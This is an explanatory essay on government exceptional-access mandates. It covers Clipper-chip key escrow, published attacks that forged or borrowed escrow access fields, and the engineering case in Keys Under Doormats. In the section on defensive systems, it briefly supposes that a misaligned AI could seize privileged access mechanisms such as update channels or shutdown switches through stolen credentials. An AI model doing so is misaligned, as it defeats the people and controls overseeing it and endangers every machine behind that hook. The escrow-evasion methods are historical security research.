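# Exceptional-access mandates as built-in systemic vulnerabilities

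## What exceptional access is and why it is disputed

Exceptional access is a way into protected data or systems that engineers build for officials and would otherwise leave out. Police might use it to read a suspect's messages, listen to a call or open a locked phone. Since the early 1990s, governments in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have proposed access mandates, laws that require companies to build or keep such a way in. Many security researchers oppose these mandates because they think the same entry point endangers everyone who uses the system. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), or the doormats report for short, makes that case at length. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts wrote it.

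The term "exceptional access" comes from a 1996 study of encryption policy by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. In the chapter *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, the study committee used "exceptional" as the opposite of "routine", to describe access that the parties to a message did not intend when they sent it. The committee identified three groups who might need such access: officials with a court order, employers who need a worker's files, and users who have lost their own key. The political dispute is almost entirely about access for officials.

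### One message between two people

Suppose Alice's phone sends Bob's phone the words "meet at six". To hide them, it uses a cipher, which is a pair of mathematical functions. In his lecture *The Crypto Wars*, Bellovin (2016), a co-author of *Keys Under Doormats*, writes these as C = F(K, P) and P = F′(K, C), where P is the readable text, C is the scrambled text and K is the key, a large random number. Designers should assume that an enemy knows both functions, so secrecy must depend entirely on the key. There must also be far too many possible keys for the enemy to try them all. The Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, has only 25 possible keys.

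Alice's phone generates a random key, called the session key, for this one exchange. Bob's phone needs the same key, and public-key encryption lets Alice's phone send it without revealing it to anyone else. Bob's phone holds two linked keys, a public one that anyone may have and a private one that never leaves the phone. Only the private key can decrypt what the public key encrypts, and nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Alice's phone encrypts the message with the session key, encrypts the session key with Bob's public key, and sends both. Bob's phone uses its private key to decrypt the session key, then uses the session key to decrypt the message.

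Encryption is end-to-end when only the two phones exchanging a message hold the keys to decrypt it, so the company that carries the message cannot read it. Email, by contrast, is usually encrypted only between the user's computer and a provider such as Google. The provider has the readable text, and police can get it from the provider with a court order.

With the scheme so far, someone could record Bob's traffic for years, then steal his private key and decrypt every session key that anyone ever sent him. Forward secrecy prevents this. The phones negotiate a new session key for each exchange, use their long-term keys only to authenticate each other, and delete the session key afterwards. A thief who breaks in can then read traffic only from the break-in until someone notices and repairs the damage.

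Key escrow adds a third party who can decrypt messages. In the version that Abelson and colleagues describe, Alice's phone encrypts the session key twice, once with Bob's public key and once with the public key of an escrow agent, a body that will unlock messages for police who bring a warrant. The phone sends both encrypted copies with the message. The cryptographer Matt Blaze points out in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the strength of the cipher no longer matters to someone who holds the agent's private key. That key also decrypts old messages as well as new ones, so this kind of escrow is incompatible with forward secrecy.

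### A stored key, a port, a weak cipher

Escrow is exceptional access by stored key. The Clipper chip, which the US government put forward in 1993, worked this way.

A network can instead contain an interception port, where equipment copies a target's traffic and passes it to the authorities. American telephone networks have such ports because of the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) of 1994. Under CALEA, a carrier must be able, on a court order or other lawful authorisation, to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen. It must also be able to supply the associated call records and deliver everything to a place the government chooses. It must do this unobtrusively and protect traffic that the authorisation does not cover.

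CALEA does not let officials dictate a specific design or forbid a feature. It also exempts "information services", which include much of what people do online. A carrier must decrypt what a customer has encrypted only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it. A carrier that offers encryption but keeps no key therefore has to give the police only the encrypted text.

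The remaining form is a deliberately weakened algorithm. In the 1990s, US export rules pushed browser makers to ship foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys, while US customers got 128-bit keys. Bellovin calculates that a thousand computers, each making a million guesses a second, would find a 40-bit key in under twenty minutes. This was equally trivial for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and any other major intelligence agency.

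Dual EC, a later and cleverer design, was a random number generator that the NSA urged on the US standards body. Such generators supply the random numbers used to make keys. Dual EC contains two constants, P and Q. Anyone who knows a number d such that Q = d × P can observe a few outputs and predict all the later ones, including keys. To everyone else the generator looks sound. The design combines a weakened algorithm with a stored key, d, and the safety of ordinary users depends on whether d stays secret.

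An intruder can use a stored key only if it leaks, and a port only by gaining control of it. Breaking a plainly weak cipher takes only computing power, which gets cheaper every year, so most recent proposals are about keys and ports.

### What officials say they lose

The best-known modern statement of the case for exceptional access is a speech that James Comey, then director of the FBI, gave at the Brookings Institution in October 2014. In *Going Dark*, Comey (2014) complained that the law had fallen behind technology, so agents increasingly could not carry out the orders that judges still granted. He divided the problem into data in motion, such as calls and live chats, and data at rest, such as the photos on a phone. For data in motion, the problem was partly that CALEA was twenty years old and did not bind most of the thousands of companies that now carry messages. For data at rest,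 the problem was that Apple had decided to encrypt phones by default so that even Apple could not unlock them, and Google was about to do the same.

Comey also argued that the usual alternatives to exceptional access fall short. Cloud backups are incomplete, and the people with the most to hide will turn them off. Call records do not include what was said. A court might try to force a suspect to reveal a password, but someone facing thirty years in prison for child abuse images will choose thirty days for contempt instead.

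He answered the security objection by saying that the FBI wanted a "front door" rather than a back door, one that was transparent and defined by law, with a court order for each use. He also argued that because adversaries will exploit any weakness they find, it is better to design the intercept in from the start than to patch something together after the police ask for access.

Comey described the murder of a twelve-year-old boy in Louisiana, the fatal beating of a two-year-old in Los Angeles, and a hit-and-run in Sacramento. He also cited a Kansas case in which phone data cleared several teenagers of rape. By his own account, investigators got the evidence in all of these cases. They show how much phone data can prove, but not how often encryption has stopped an investigation.

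In January 2015, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, argued that no means of communication should be out of reach of a warrant signed personally by the home secretary. According to Out-Law News, he said the state had always been able to read a letter or listen to a call in extreme cases.

The European case for exceptional access is more recent and gentler in tone. According to the European Commission's *Lawful access to data* (2025), about 85 percent of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence. On its encryption page, the Commission also cites studies in which around 70 percent of popular chat platforms had end-to-end encryption. There it calls strong encryption necessary for security and privacy, and promises to look for technical solutions that safeguard both.

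### The forecast of 1992

Officials had given a similar warning before. According to Abelson and colleagues, the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit predicted in 1992 that court-ordered wiretaps would become useless within three years. It expected at most 40 percent to be intelligible, and in the worst case none. Abelson and colleagues write that this did not happen, and that by 2015 police had far better surveillance than in 1992.

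Encryption rarely blocked wiretaps between 2001 and 2014, according to court statistics. The Mercatus Center (2016), a research centre in Virginia, counted 32,539 wiretap orders in that period. Investigators encountered encryption in 147 of them and could not get past it in 15.

Encryption has since become a bigger obstacle to wiretaps. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that year. State and federal investigators met encryption in 525 of them and failed to decipher it in 486, or 28 percent of all authorised wiretaps. The share is about 35 percent if the 329 wiretaps for which prosecutors sent no data are excluded. When investigators met encryption before 2015, they got through it about nine times in ten, compared with 7 percent of the time in 2025. The 1992 forecast was badly wrong about 1995, and failures are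 still well below the 60 percent it implied, but anyone who still cites it as proof that police lose nothing is relying on old numbers.

The FBI replies that such counts were always too low. In The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015), the FBI official Amy Hess explains that agents who expect a target to use encryption do not bother to pursue a wiretap. This is a fair point, since the statistics omit wiretaps that agents never applied for, but it is hard to test. Asked how often encryption stymied investigations, Kiran Raj of the Justice Department agreed that a sense of scale was important but gave no figure. The yearly number of wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, which fits Hess's account but also fits others. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts attributes part of the latest drop to a backlog that the drug enforcement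 agency had cleared the year before.

Wiretap counts also leave out locked phones and encrypted disks. As early as 1996, the National Academies Press study described encrypted files as arguably a much larger threat to police work than encrypted calls, because police seize records in far more cases than they tap lines.

### The researchers' argument in four premises

Abelson and colleagues do not number their argument, but its core comes down to four premises.

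1. The access must exist for all users. Nobody knows in advance whom the police will need to investigate, so the provider has to build the way in for everyone.
2. It must stay available. Police want answers fast, and in the authors' view this makes it impractical to keep the keys offline or split them among several holders, as engineers normally would with secrets of such value.
3. Someone must hold it, whether the provider, a police agency or a third party. Any holder has staff who might abuse the key and computers that others might break into.
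4. It works the same way for a thief as for a lawful holder. A warrant settles who may use the key. The decryption is arithmetic, and it comes out the same whoever does it.

The fourth premise poses a problem for the "front door", because Comey's court orders and Cameron's personally signed warrants restrain officials who obey the law but not a person who has copied the key. The second premise looks the most open to challenge, since a legislature could accept slow access in return for keeping the keys in a vault.

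People on both sides of the dispute shift between two conclusions. The weaker one is that exceptional access raises the risk for everyone who uses the system, and the stronger one is that someone will in fact abuse it. *Keys Under Doormats* contains both. It says that access for thousands of agencies will "necessarily increase the risk" of a hijack, and elsewhere it raises the question of who will be liable "when (not if)" the critical keys get out.

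Beyond the four premises, the weak conclusion requires only that no holder is perfectly secure and that the mechanism brings no security gain to offset the danger. The strong conclusion also depends on how many holders there are and how likely each is to lose the key. If each holder had a 1 percent chance of losing the key each year, an invented figure, the chance of a loss within ten years would be a little under 10 percent with one holder. With a hundred independent holders, any of whom can open the system, it would be 63 percent within a single year. "When, not if" may therefore be right for a key that thousands of police forces can use but wrong for one that a single well-guarded office keeps. The true rates can be estimated only from the record of real break-ins.

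An official can also accept the weak conclusion and still want the mandate. William Barr, then US attorney general, did roughly that in a July 2019 speech. He doubted that anyone could show a material increase in risk, but he also compared a world with 99 percent assurance against cyber threats and 80 percent of the access police want with a world of 99.5 percent assurance and no access, and called the choice clear. *William Barr Says One New and Important Thing That Changes the Policy* (Lin, 2019) quotes the passage. Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, believed this was the first time the Justice Department had admitted it would ask the public to accept less security in exchange for access. He welcomed the admission because the two sides should be arguing about the size of the risk.

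Lin is right about that, though Barr's percentages were hypothetical and treat insecurity as a small risk that each consumer bears separately. If the first and fourth premises hold, losing a master key exposes everyone at once, and an average describes that kind of harm poorly. Comey conceded in a later post, *Encryption, Public Safety, and "Going Dark"*, that Americans might decide the benefits of universal strong encryption outweigh its drawbacks.

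### The same question about defensive systems

Exceptional access for police overlaps with the access that others get through privileged hooks. A privileged hook is a built-in control in a defensive system that lets its holder read, change or stop many machines at once. Security software, software update channels and remote shutdown switches all have such hooks. Abelson and colleagues touch on the overlap when they imagine police with a warrant asking a vendor to send a monitoring tool, disguised as an upgrade, to one device identified by its serial number. They also liken exceptional access to a scheme for steering every airliner from the ground, which would help during a hijacking but carries enormous risks the rest of the time.

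A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such a system could run software and use passwords, it could try to take over a privileged access mechanism, as a human intruder would, because one stolen credential gives control of many machines.

The four premises seem to fit these hooks quite well. An update channel reaches every customer, has to work at short notice, belongs to some company, and will deliver anything with the right signature. The benefits differ, though. Exceptional access helps the police, and the people whose phones contain it benefit at most indirectly. A security hook protects the same machines it could be used against, so removing it would also take away some of their protection.

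## How the Clipper chip stored keys for the government, and how it failed

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a box that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with a similar box. It used DES, then the government's standard cipher, with a 56-bit key. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials feared criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed a replacement chip with exceptional access built in, and AT&T agreed to use it in exchange for government orders. A February 1993 briefing document, posted online by the privacy group EPIC, mentions 9,000 boxes at about $1,000 each.

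The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The design became a federal standard in February 1994, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, published the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The standard was voluntary for federal agencies and everyone else, so Clipper was not an access mandate.

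### Three keys and an access field

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key and about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. The NSA kept Skipjack secret. In *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), NIST explained that anyone who knew the cipher could build devices that used it without escrow. For the same reason, Skipjack came only in chips that resist attempts to open them and read their contents.

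Each chip worked with three keys, all 80 bits long:

- The session key encrypts one call.
- The unit key belongs to one chip and never changes. It encrypts session keys, not calls.
- The family key is the same in every chip.

A Clipper chip refuses to decrypt a call until it receives a valid Law Enforcement Access Field, or access field for short, from the chip at the other end. To make one, the sending chip encrypts the session key with its unit key, which gives 80 bits. It adds its own 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other data so that the receiver can detect changes. Then it encrypts all 128 bits with the family key:

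access field = E(family key, serial number | E(unit key, session key) | checksum)

Here E means encryption and the upright bar joins one string to the next.

Two escrow agents, NIST and an office of the Treasury, each held one of the two 80-bit strings needed to reconstruct each unit key. Combining the strings by exclusive-or, which compares them bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, produced the key. A thief had to steal the strings from both agencies, because one string alone reveals nothing about the key. Each bit of the missing string is equally likely to make the corresponding key bit a 0 or a 1.

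### From a wiretap to a readable call

In September 1994, *Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, described how police would use the escrow system. Denning was a computer scientist at Georgetown University who had reviewed Skipjack for the government, and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST.

1. Police obtain a wiretap order, and the phone company sends them the target's line. If the calls sound encrypted, police pass them through a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board.
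2. The processor holds the family key. It removes the outer layer of encryption from the access field and displays the serial number of the target's chip.
3. Police send that number to both escrow agents and certify that they have a lawful wiretap and when it expires. A government lawyer confirms this.
4. Two officers from each agent take a floppy disk with their half of the unit key to the police site by hand. The processor combines the halves.
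5. With the unit key, the processor decrypts the session key in each access field, verifies the checksum and decrypts the call. Both speakers use the same session key, so one unit key opens both sides of the conversation. It also opens calls that police recorded while they waited for the disks.
6. When the order expires, police erase the unit key and the agents receive confirmation. If none arrives, they alert the Justice Department.

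Denning and Smid defended the scheme by listing its safeguards. No one could open a safe or program a chip alone. The officers who carried the disks had no decrypt processor, and the people with processors had no keys. Every release left an audit record. They wrote that these measures were meant to make the risk of unauthorised access negligible, but said they were not giving a risk assessment.

The safeguards would have stopped a single dishonest clerk, but they had gaps. The standard called for two independently generated key halves, but by Denning and Smid's own account, a single workstation in a secure room generated each unit key and then computed the halves from it. The complete key existed on that workstation and later in the police's processor. One industry group warned NIST that anyone who obtained a unit key could decrypt everything its owner had encrypted or ever would. NIST replied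 that procedures for controlling the key were outside the standard, and that future chips could include technical controls.

The family key was also exposed because every customer's chip contained a copy. NIST cited estimates that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to break into the chip. Someone who extracted the family key still could not read calls, but could learn the serial number of the chip used in any call they intercepted. If they also had the Skipjack algorithm and the method for constructing the access field, they could build phones that worked with Clipper phones but evaded escrow.

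Couriers with floppy disks were also meant to be temporary. Denning and Smid expected a later system to send keys electronically and aimed to have police decrypting within two hours of a valid request. This illustrates the second premise of the researchers' argument, because connected computers would have replaced locked safes to meet the demand for speed.

No one knows how well the safeguards would have worked. By mid-1994 the escrow agents had released no operational keys, and the scheme never grew large enough to give thieves much reason to steal keys.

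### Blaze's forged access field

A different flaw made Clipper famous. In early 1994 NSA officials visited AT&T's Bell Labs, where Blaze worked, to answer questions about escrow. Blaze and his colleague Bellovin posted a summary online with the NSA's permission, and a week later the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters. He left with samples of Tessera, a plug-in computer card with a more advanced escrow chip. Software could communicate with the chip directly, which made experiments much easier than with AT&T's sealed box.

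*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) examines how the chip forces people to send a valid access field. The receiving chip knows the session key and the family key, but not the sender's unit key or which serial number to expect, so it cannot tell whether the field really contains the session key. It can check only the 16-bit checksum.

Blaze found that the obvious tricks failed. The chip rejected a field left over from an earlier session key and a field with any one of its 128 bits flipped. The checksum evidently depended on the session key, the rest of the field and the initialization vector, a random starting value that the chip generated for each encryption.

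A random field, however, will sometimes pass. Of the 2^128 possible fields, 2^112 have a checksum that fits a given session key and starting value, so the probability that a random one passes is

p = 2^112 / 2^128 = 1 / 2^16 = 1 / 65,536.

The sender needs 1/p tries on average, or 65,536. The sender can make them all in private, because the sender's own card tests a field the same way the receiver's does.

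Blaze ran the test on a prototype card in an external reader connected to a Sun Sparc-10 workstation. Each try took about 38 milliseconds, so an average search of 65,536 tries would take about 42 minutes, or under 45 seconds with sixty cards working in parallel. He built a small file-encryption program that used the forged fields, and apart from the delay it worked exactly like the approved version. Police who intercepted such a field would find a correct checksum with a random serial number and a random session key. Blaze acknowledges that Ken Shirriff had pointed out the checksum's weakness on an internet discussion group in January 1994.

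Two people who both wanted to evade escrow had an even easier method. The sender could leave out the access field, and the receiver's chip could generate one and feed it back to itself. This took no searching, and Blaze thought it the hardest method to prevent.

Neither method helps an eavesdropper. Blaze wrote that nothing in his paper would let an attacker read encrypted traffic, and that users who evaded escrow were in a sense safer, since they had removed one possible line of attack. His result is good evidence that exceptional-access mechanisms are hard to build correctly, because the NSA, with some of the best cryptographers in the world, built one that a determined user could switch off with software. It does not prove that exceptional access endangers users, though it is often cited as proof. The third and fourth premises concern whether escrow agents lose keys and what thieves do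 with them, and Blaze's result is not evidence about either.

### The replies, and the trouble with repairs

NIST made the same point in its own defence on 2 June 1994. Its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* stressed that the attack did not compromise users' privacy and was too slow for telephone calls. It added that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow.

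In *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), AT&T's spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch that Blaze's finding concerned a proposed extension and did not apply to the telephone standard, because users of a Clipper phone could not reach the access field. He added that Clipper itself had not undergone this kind of testing. Denning and Smid agreed that the AT&T device was safe from Blaze's search, since it had no connection for testing fields and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly.

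NIST insisted that the NSA had known the checksum was weak, in a technical fact sheet that Ferguson (1994) passed on to a mailing list under the title *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. According to the fact sheet, telephone engineers worried that noisy lines would corrupt a long field and at first opposed any checksum. They eventually accepted one on condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum. An unnamed NSA source nevertheless called Blaze's paper "a major embarrassment for the program" in CyberWire Dispatch. The official account is still plausible, because the length of the checksum was public and its strength is easy to calculate from that. If the account is true, the designers knowingly accepted a weak checksum because the data for third-party access had to share limited space with everything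 else the phones needed.

The possible repairs had drawbacks too. Slowing each check to two seconds would irritate honest callers and make the forger's search only about fifty times longer. Blaze's neater repair was to put only 64 bits of the encrypted session key in the field and let police find the other 16 by trial. This would require redesigning the chips, but it would make room for a 32-bit checksum, and at 38 milliseconds a try, one card would then need about five years to forge a field.

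NIST and the NSA chose to change the production cards, and Denning and Smid mention a counter that could lock a card after too many invalid access fields. Such a counter would serve only the police, and Blaze had already warned that it would let an attacker who could inject noise into a line disable someone else's device.

### Borrowing an innocent person's field

In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995), Frankel and Yung reported experiments on the MYK-78T, the chip from the AT&T telephone box. They called their attack "squeezing".

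Suppose a criminal has an encrypted conversation with Alice, which gives him the session key, Alice's access field and the starting value that goes with it. He reuses all three in a call to an accomplice. The accomplice's chip accepts the field because everything the checksum covers still matches. Police who tap the call find Alice's serial number, and the escrow agents give them her unit key. That key decrypts the criminal's call, but it also decrypts everything of Alice's that the police have recorded.

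A chip picks a new starting value whenever it encrypts, and Alice's field would not match the new value. Frankel and Yung got around this by putting the chip in decryption mode, where it accepts a starting value from outside, and feeding it a string of zeros. The chip then output the stream of bits it would normally combine with a message, and they combined that stream with the message themselves. They tested this method with two chips on a laboratory board and confirmed that it worked.

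They also described a version for two people who both want to evade escrow. The pair compute a second key from their session key. They encrypt the conversation with the session key but send access fields generated for the second key. Before decrypting, each person replaces the field they received with a correct one from their own chip. Police see a valid serial number and checksum but recover the wrong key. The attack works in real time on a telephone call, and neither a longer checksum nor a counter stops it, so it undercuts NIST's assurance that telephony was safe.

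The official reply to Blaze applies here too, because two people willing to tamper with their phones could use another cipher. The attack on Alice is more troubling, since she has done nothing wrong and her key is released from escrow anyway. But it was not easy to carry out. The AT&T boxes negotiated session keys so that neither side could choose the key alone, so the attackers needed a partner and access to the key outside the sealed part of the chip. Alice's key also went to the police rather than to a thief. Frankel and Yung thought that tying each session key to the identities of both chips would have prevented this attack.

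### Why the government gave up

Clipper had little support even before Blaze's paper. NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, and nearly all of the 298 from industry and individuals opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of these, so they do not measure public opinion. But the objections from computer companies were harder to dismiss.

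The product also sold badly. By the 1990s software could encrypt at almost no extra cost, while Clipper needed a special chip that cost $26 once programmed, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. The NSA seems to have hoped that government orders would cover the fixed costs and leave rival products unable to compete on price, as officials hint in *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (1994), the summary from the Bell Labs visit. But the government was the only major customer, and most of its boxes sat unopened in storage for over ten years, as Blaze writes in the photo caption *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. NIST had estimated that escrow would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Spread over 9,000 boxes, the running cost alone comes to nearly $1,800 per box each year, which is more than the box cost.

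Clipper was also voluntary. NIST's best answer to Blaze was that evaders would use other products, but that was also a reason to doubt that Clipper would catch them. The FBI saw this problem, and EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* cites released documents in which the bureau concluded that encryption of the Clipper type would have to be mandatory. However, the administration had promised not to propose laws restricting encryption.

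Export control was the government's remaining means of promoting escrow. Strong encryption legally counted as a munition, and companies that accepted escrow could export it more easily. After Clipper faded, the government offered similar bargains for escrow in software, later renamed "key recovery". *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) examined the technical risks of such schemes. But export controls were giving the government less leverage. Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had spread around the world, and in 1996 prosecutors dropped their investigation of its export. The same year, a federal judge ruled in Daniel Bernstein's case that source code is speech under the First Amendment, although another judge threw out a similar challenge. Congress passed neither the bills that favoured escrow nor those that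 would have lifted restrictions on encryption. The administration loosened the export rules in stages from 1996, and in September 1999 it removed nearly all limits on retail products.

Accounts disagree about the main reason the Clipper chip failed. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the chip. Blaze says only that he may have hastened its end, and believes that the expense of hardware and the danger of a growing key database would have ended it anyway. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the policy and concluded that the decisive factor was industry's argument that escrow would hold back American technology companies abroad.

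Jarvis and Martin's explanation fits the dates best. The government kept pursuing escrow for years after Blaze's paper, and a short checksum in one chip was no reason to abandon escrow in software. But their evidence is thin, since the interviews took place in 2021 and, as they point out, the participants had reputations to protect. None of the accounts attributes the end of the policy to a stolen key.

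The Escrowed Encryption Standard remained a federal standard until October 2015, three months after *Keys Under Doormats* appeared. According to the Federal Register, one industry organisation sent comments on NIST's proposal to withdraw the standard, and supported it.

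## The engineering reasons in the doormats report

By 1997 the US government had moved on from the Clipper chip to escrow in software, and companies kept proposing new versions of it, so finding a flaw in one design no longer settled much. Eleven cryptographers and security engineers, including Blaze and Bellovin, looked instead for problems that every design would share, and published them in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. In 2015 all eleven joined four others to write *Keys Under Doormats*, which applies the same reasoning to messaging apps and smartphones.

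### A secret key in constant use

In 1997, Abelson and colleagues began by describing what governments wanted. US rules required an escrow agent to answer police within two hours, day or night, and a British proposal allowed one hour. Police wanted access without the user's knowledge to calls and other traffic as well as stored files, in practically every encryption product.

Abelson and colleagues argued that any system that meets these demands needs a secret key, or a collection of them, that is both "highly sensitive and highly-available". These two properties conflict. In the preface to the 1998 edition, they point out that a company can keep spare copies of its own keys in a bank's safe deposit box because it will rarely need them in a hurry. An escrow agent can't store keys this way if it has a two-hour deadline.

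The deadline also leaves little time for checks. For each request, the agent must identify the officer, verify the court order, match it to the right user and dates, recover the key, send it securely and keep a record. The United States alone had more than 17,000 police agencies that might send requests. An agent cannot know all their officers by sight, so it must rely on electronic identification, which itself depends on keys. A thief who stole one officer's signing key could forge requests for many other people's keys.

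Secrecy removes another check. When a business recovers an employee's key, the employee usually knows and would notice if someone did so without good reason. Police access has to be covert, so the person with the most cause to complain never finds out.

*Keys Under Doormats* also considers how far careful design could limit the damage. Escrow with a single key pair for all users is easy to build and analyse, but one theft exposes everyone. According to the 1997 report, several commercial products used almost exactly this design. Giving each user a separate key would limit the damage from one theft to one person, but the escrow agent would then have to create, distribute and track millions of keys, with new opportunities for mistakes.

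### Old messages and forged messages

In their first scenario in 2015, Abelson and colleagues considered a global end-to-end encrypted messaging app, such as Signal or WhatsApp. The obvious way to give police access would be to escrow the session keys, but that would undo forward secrecy, which the big companies were then adopting as fast as they could.

Suppose an intruder gets into a firm's network and copies its keys, and the staff remove him after ten days. With forward secrecy, he can read only those ten days of traffic. But if the app has also encrypted every session key with an escrow key that has been in use for five years, and the intruder steals that key too, he can read all five years of traffic. He can also read the messages of everyone else whose phone used the same escrow key.

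The attacker does need a recording of the old traffic. A large intelligence agency may well have one, but an ordinary thief probably doesn't. Forward secrecy also doesn't protect messages that people keep on their phones, which is partly why "Keys Under Doormats" mentions the spread of disappearing messages and of companies that delete email after 90 days. Still, the difference between ten days and five years matters to anyone whose enemies record traffic first and look for keys later.

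The agent could reduce the loss by changing the escrow key every month and destroying each old private key after a year. In the example, that would cut the exposure from five years to a little over one. If police want to read messages up to a year old, the exposure could not go much lower, because a thief could use whatever lets police decrypt those messages. Police who only want to intercept messages from the date of the warrant onwards need no old keys, so earlier messages can stay safe. However, Abelson and colleagues warn that real-time access for police also makes real-time access easier for intruders.

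An escrowed session key can also be used to forge messages. Modern apps mostly use authenticated encryption, in which one temporary key both encrypts a message and produces a tag, a short check value that depends on every character. When Alice sends Bob a message, his phone recomputes the tag with the same key and rejects the message if the tags differ. But anyone with the key can compute a correct tag. An escrow agent, or someone who stole the key from one, could encrypt "meet at nine", attach the right tag and insert the message into the connection, and Bob's phone would accept it as Alice's. Once the session ends, the phones no longer accept that key, although its holder could still fabricate a convincing record of the conversation.

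App makers could return to the 1990s practice of using one key for secrecy and another for authentication, and escrow only the first. Abelson and colleagues object that this doubles the computing work and gives programmers more chances to make mistakes. A modern phone can probably handle the extra work, so the risk of mistakes is the stronger objection. Cryptographers still consider exceptional access incompatible with forward secrecy and single-key authenticated encryption, as Preneel (2026) does in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*.

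### Code that has to work everywhere and stay hidden

Adding features to a program tends to add security holes, because each feature can interact with the others in ways nobody planned. Abelson and colleagues accept that wiretapping ports in telephone networks are manageable to some degree, because carriers use similar equipment and can afford staff to look after it. An access mandate for apps would require hundreds of thousands of developers, many of them tiny firms, to add the same delicate function to different products.

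Even experts cannot quickly tell whether an exceptional-access function is sound, so engineers might get the protocol right without knowing it. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a well-known protocol for secure connections in 1978, and Gavin Lowe found a flaw in it in 1995. In slides on the work of Abelson and colleagues, Bellovin calls exceptional access a "low-assurance" solution for this reason.

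Secret use makes testing harder still. Developers fix ordinary features when users complain that they are broken, but a function for covert police access is meant to be hidden from users, so they cannot report that it has malfunctioned or that the wrong person has used it.

The evidence for the complexity argument is mixed. Abelson and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a missing check in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL that remained in the code for two years and left 17 percent of websites open to data theft. But Heartbleed had nothing to do with police access, so it shows only that encryption software is hard to write even when it doesn't have to provide such access. Clipper's known flaws helped users evade the police but did not expose anyone's calls to thieves.

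A better example is FREAK, an attack that researchers discovered in 2015. As the National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) explains, some software still supported the weak ciphers that US export rules had imposed in the 1990s. An attacker who controlled the connection between a browser and a website could force both to use them. The US government had dropped nearly all of those rules by 2000, but website operators did not want to turn away customers with old software, so the weakness remained fifteen years later. An escrow function that millions of devices relied on might be just as hard to remove.

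The National Academies also raise a counterargument. If a law required access, the mainstream apps that complied would have large companies behind them, while the apps that evaded it might come from small groups with less expertise. A user who switched to avoid the police could end up less secure. But the same study notes in a footnote that two people developed Signal, which experts believe to be secure. The complexity argument therefore applies to comparing one app with and without an access function, not to predicting which of two different apps is safer.

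### Many holders and little time

An access key is worth far more to a thief than any one user's key, and the risk of losing it grows with the number of people who hold it. Let p be the chance that one holder loses the key in a given year, and n the number of holders. One holder keeps the key safe with probability 1 − p. If the holders are independent, all of them keep it safe with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one loses it is

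1 − (1 − p)^n.

Abelson and colleagues give no figures for p. If p were 0.1 percent, each holder would lose the key about once in a thousand years. With 1,000 holders, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, each holder would have to lose the key only about once in 100,000 years, and no organisation could show that it meets that standard.

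The formula makes two assumptions that may not hold in real systems. The first is that losses are independent. If all the holders run the same software, one flaw can expose many of them together, so a year with no loss is more likely than the formula suggests, but a bad year is much worse. The second is that every holder can open everything. The maker of a phone could instead hold the key and unlock devices when police request it. A thief with a stolen police login would then have to submit false requests one at a time. With 17,000 agencies, some false requests would be close to certain, but each would expose one person rather than the whole country.

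Keeping the key in one place reduces the number of holders but makes a break-in more damaging. Abelson and colleagues point to the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept personnel records for many federal agencies. Intruders who broke into it got sensitive data from all of them. Intruders have also taken over lawful intercept systems, in Greece from 2004 and in Italy over a decade with the help of insiders.

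Engineers have a standard defence for a key this valuable. They split it into shares, for example five, so that any three can decrypt and two are useless. If each share has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets three or more in a year is about 1 in 100,000. An undivided key with the same guard would have a 1 in 100 chance of being stolen. Engineers can also keep each share on a computer with no network connection.

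Requiring fast access undermines both measures. If police must have an answer within two hours, the people holding the key shares have to be on duty day and night, and connected computers have to fetch and combine the shares. Those computers and the assembled key become new targets. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 1997 that splitting a key in half at least doubles the agent's costs.

Heavy use has a similar effect. The National Academies thought it reasonable to expect tens of thousands of requests a year to unlock phones in the United States. Even 10,000 would mean one every 53 minutes, so there would be little point in locking the access key in a safe. Bellovin estimates that companies use their keys for signing software updates tens of times a year, but would need an access key tens of times a day.

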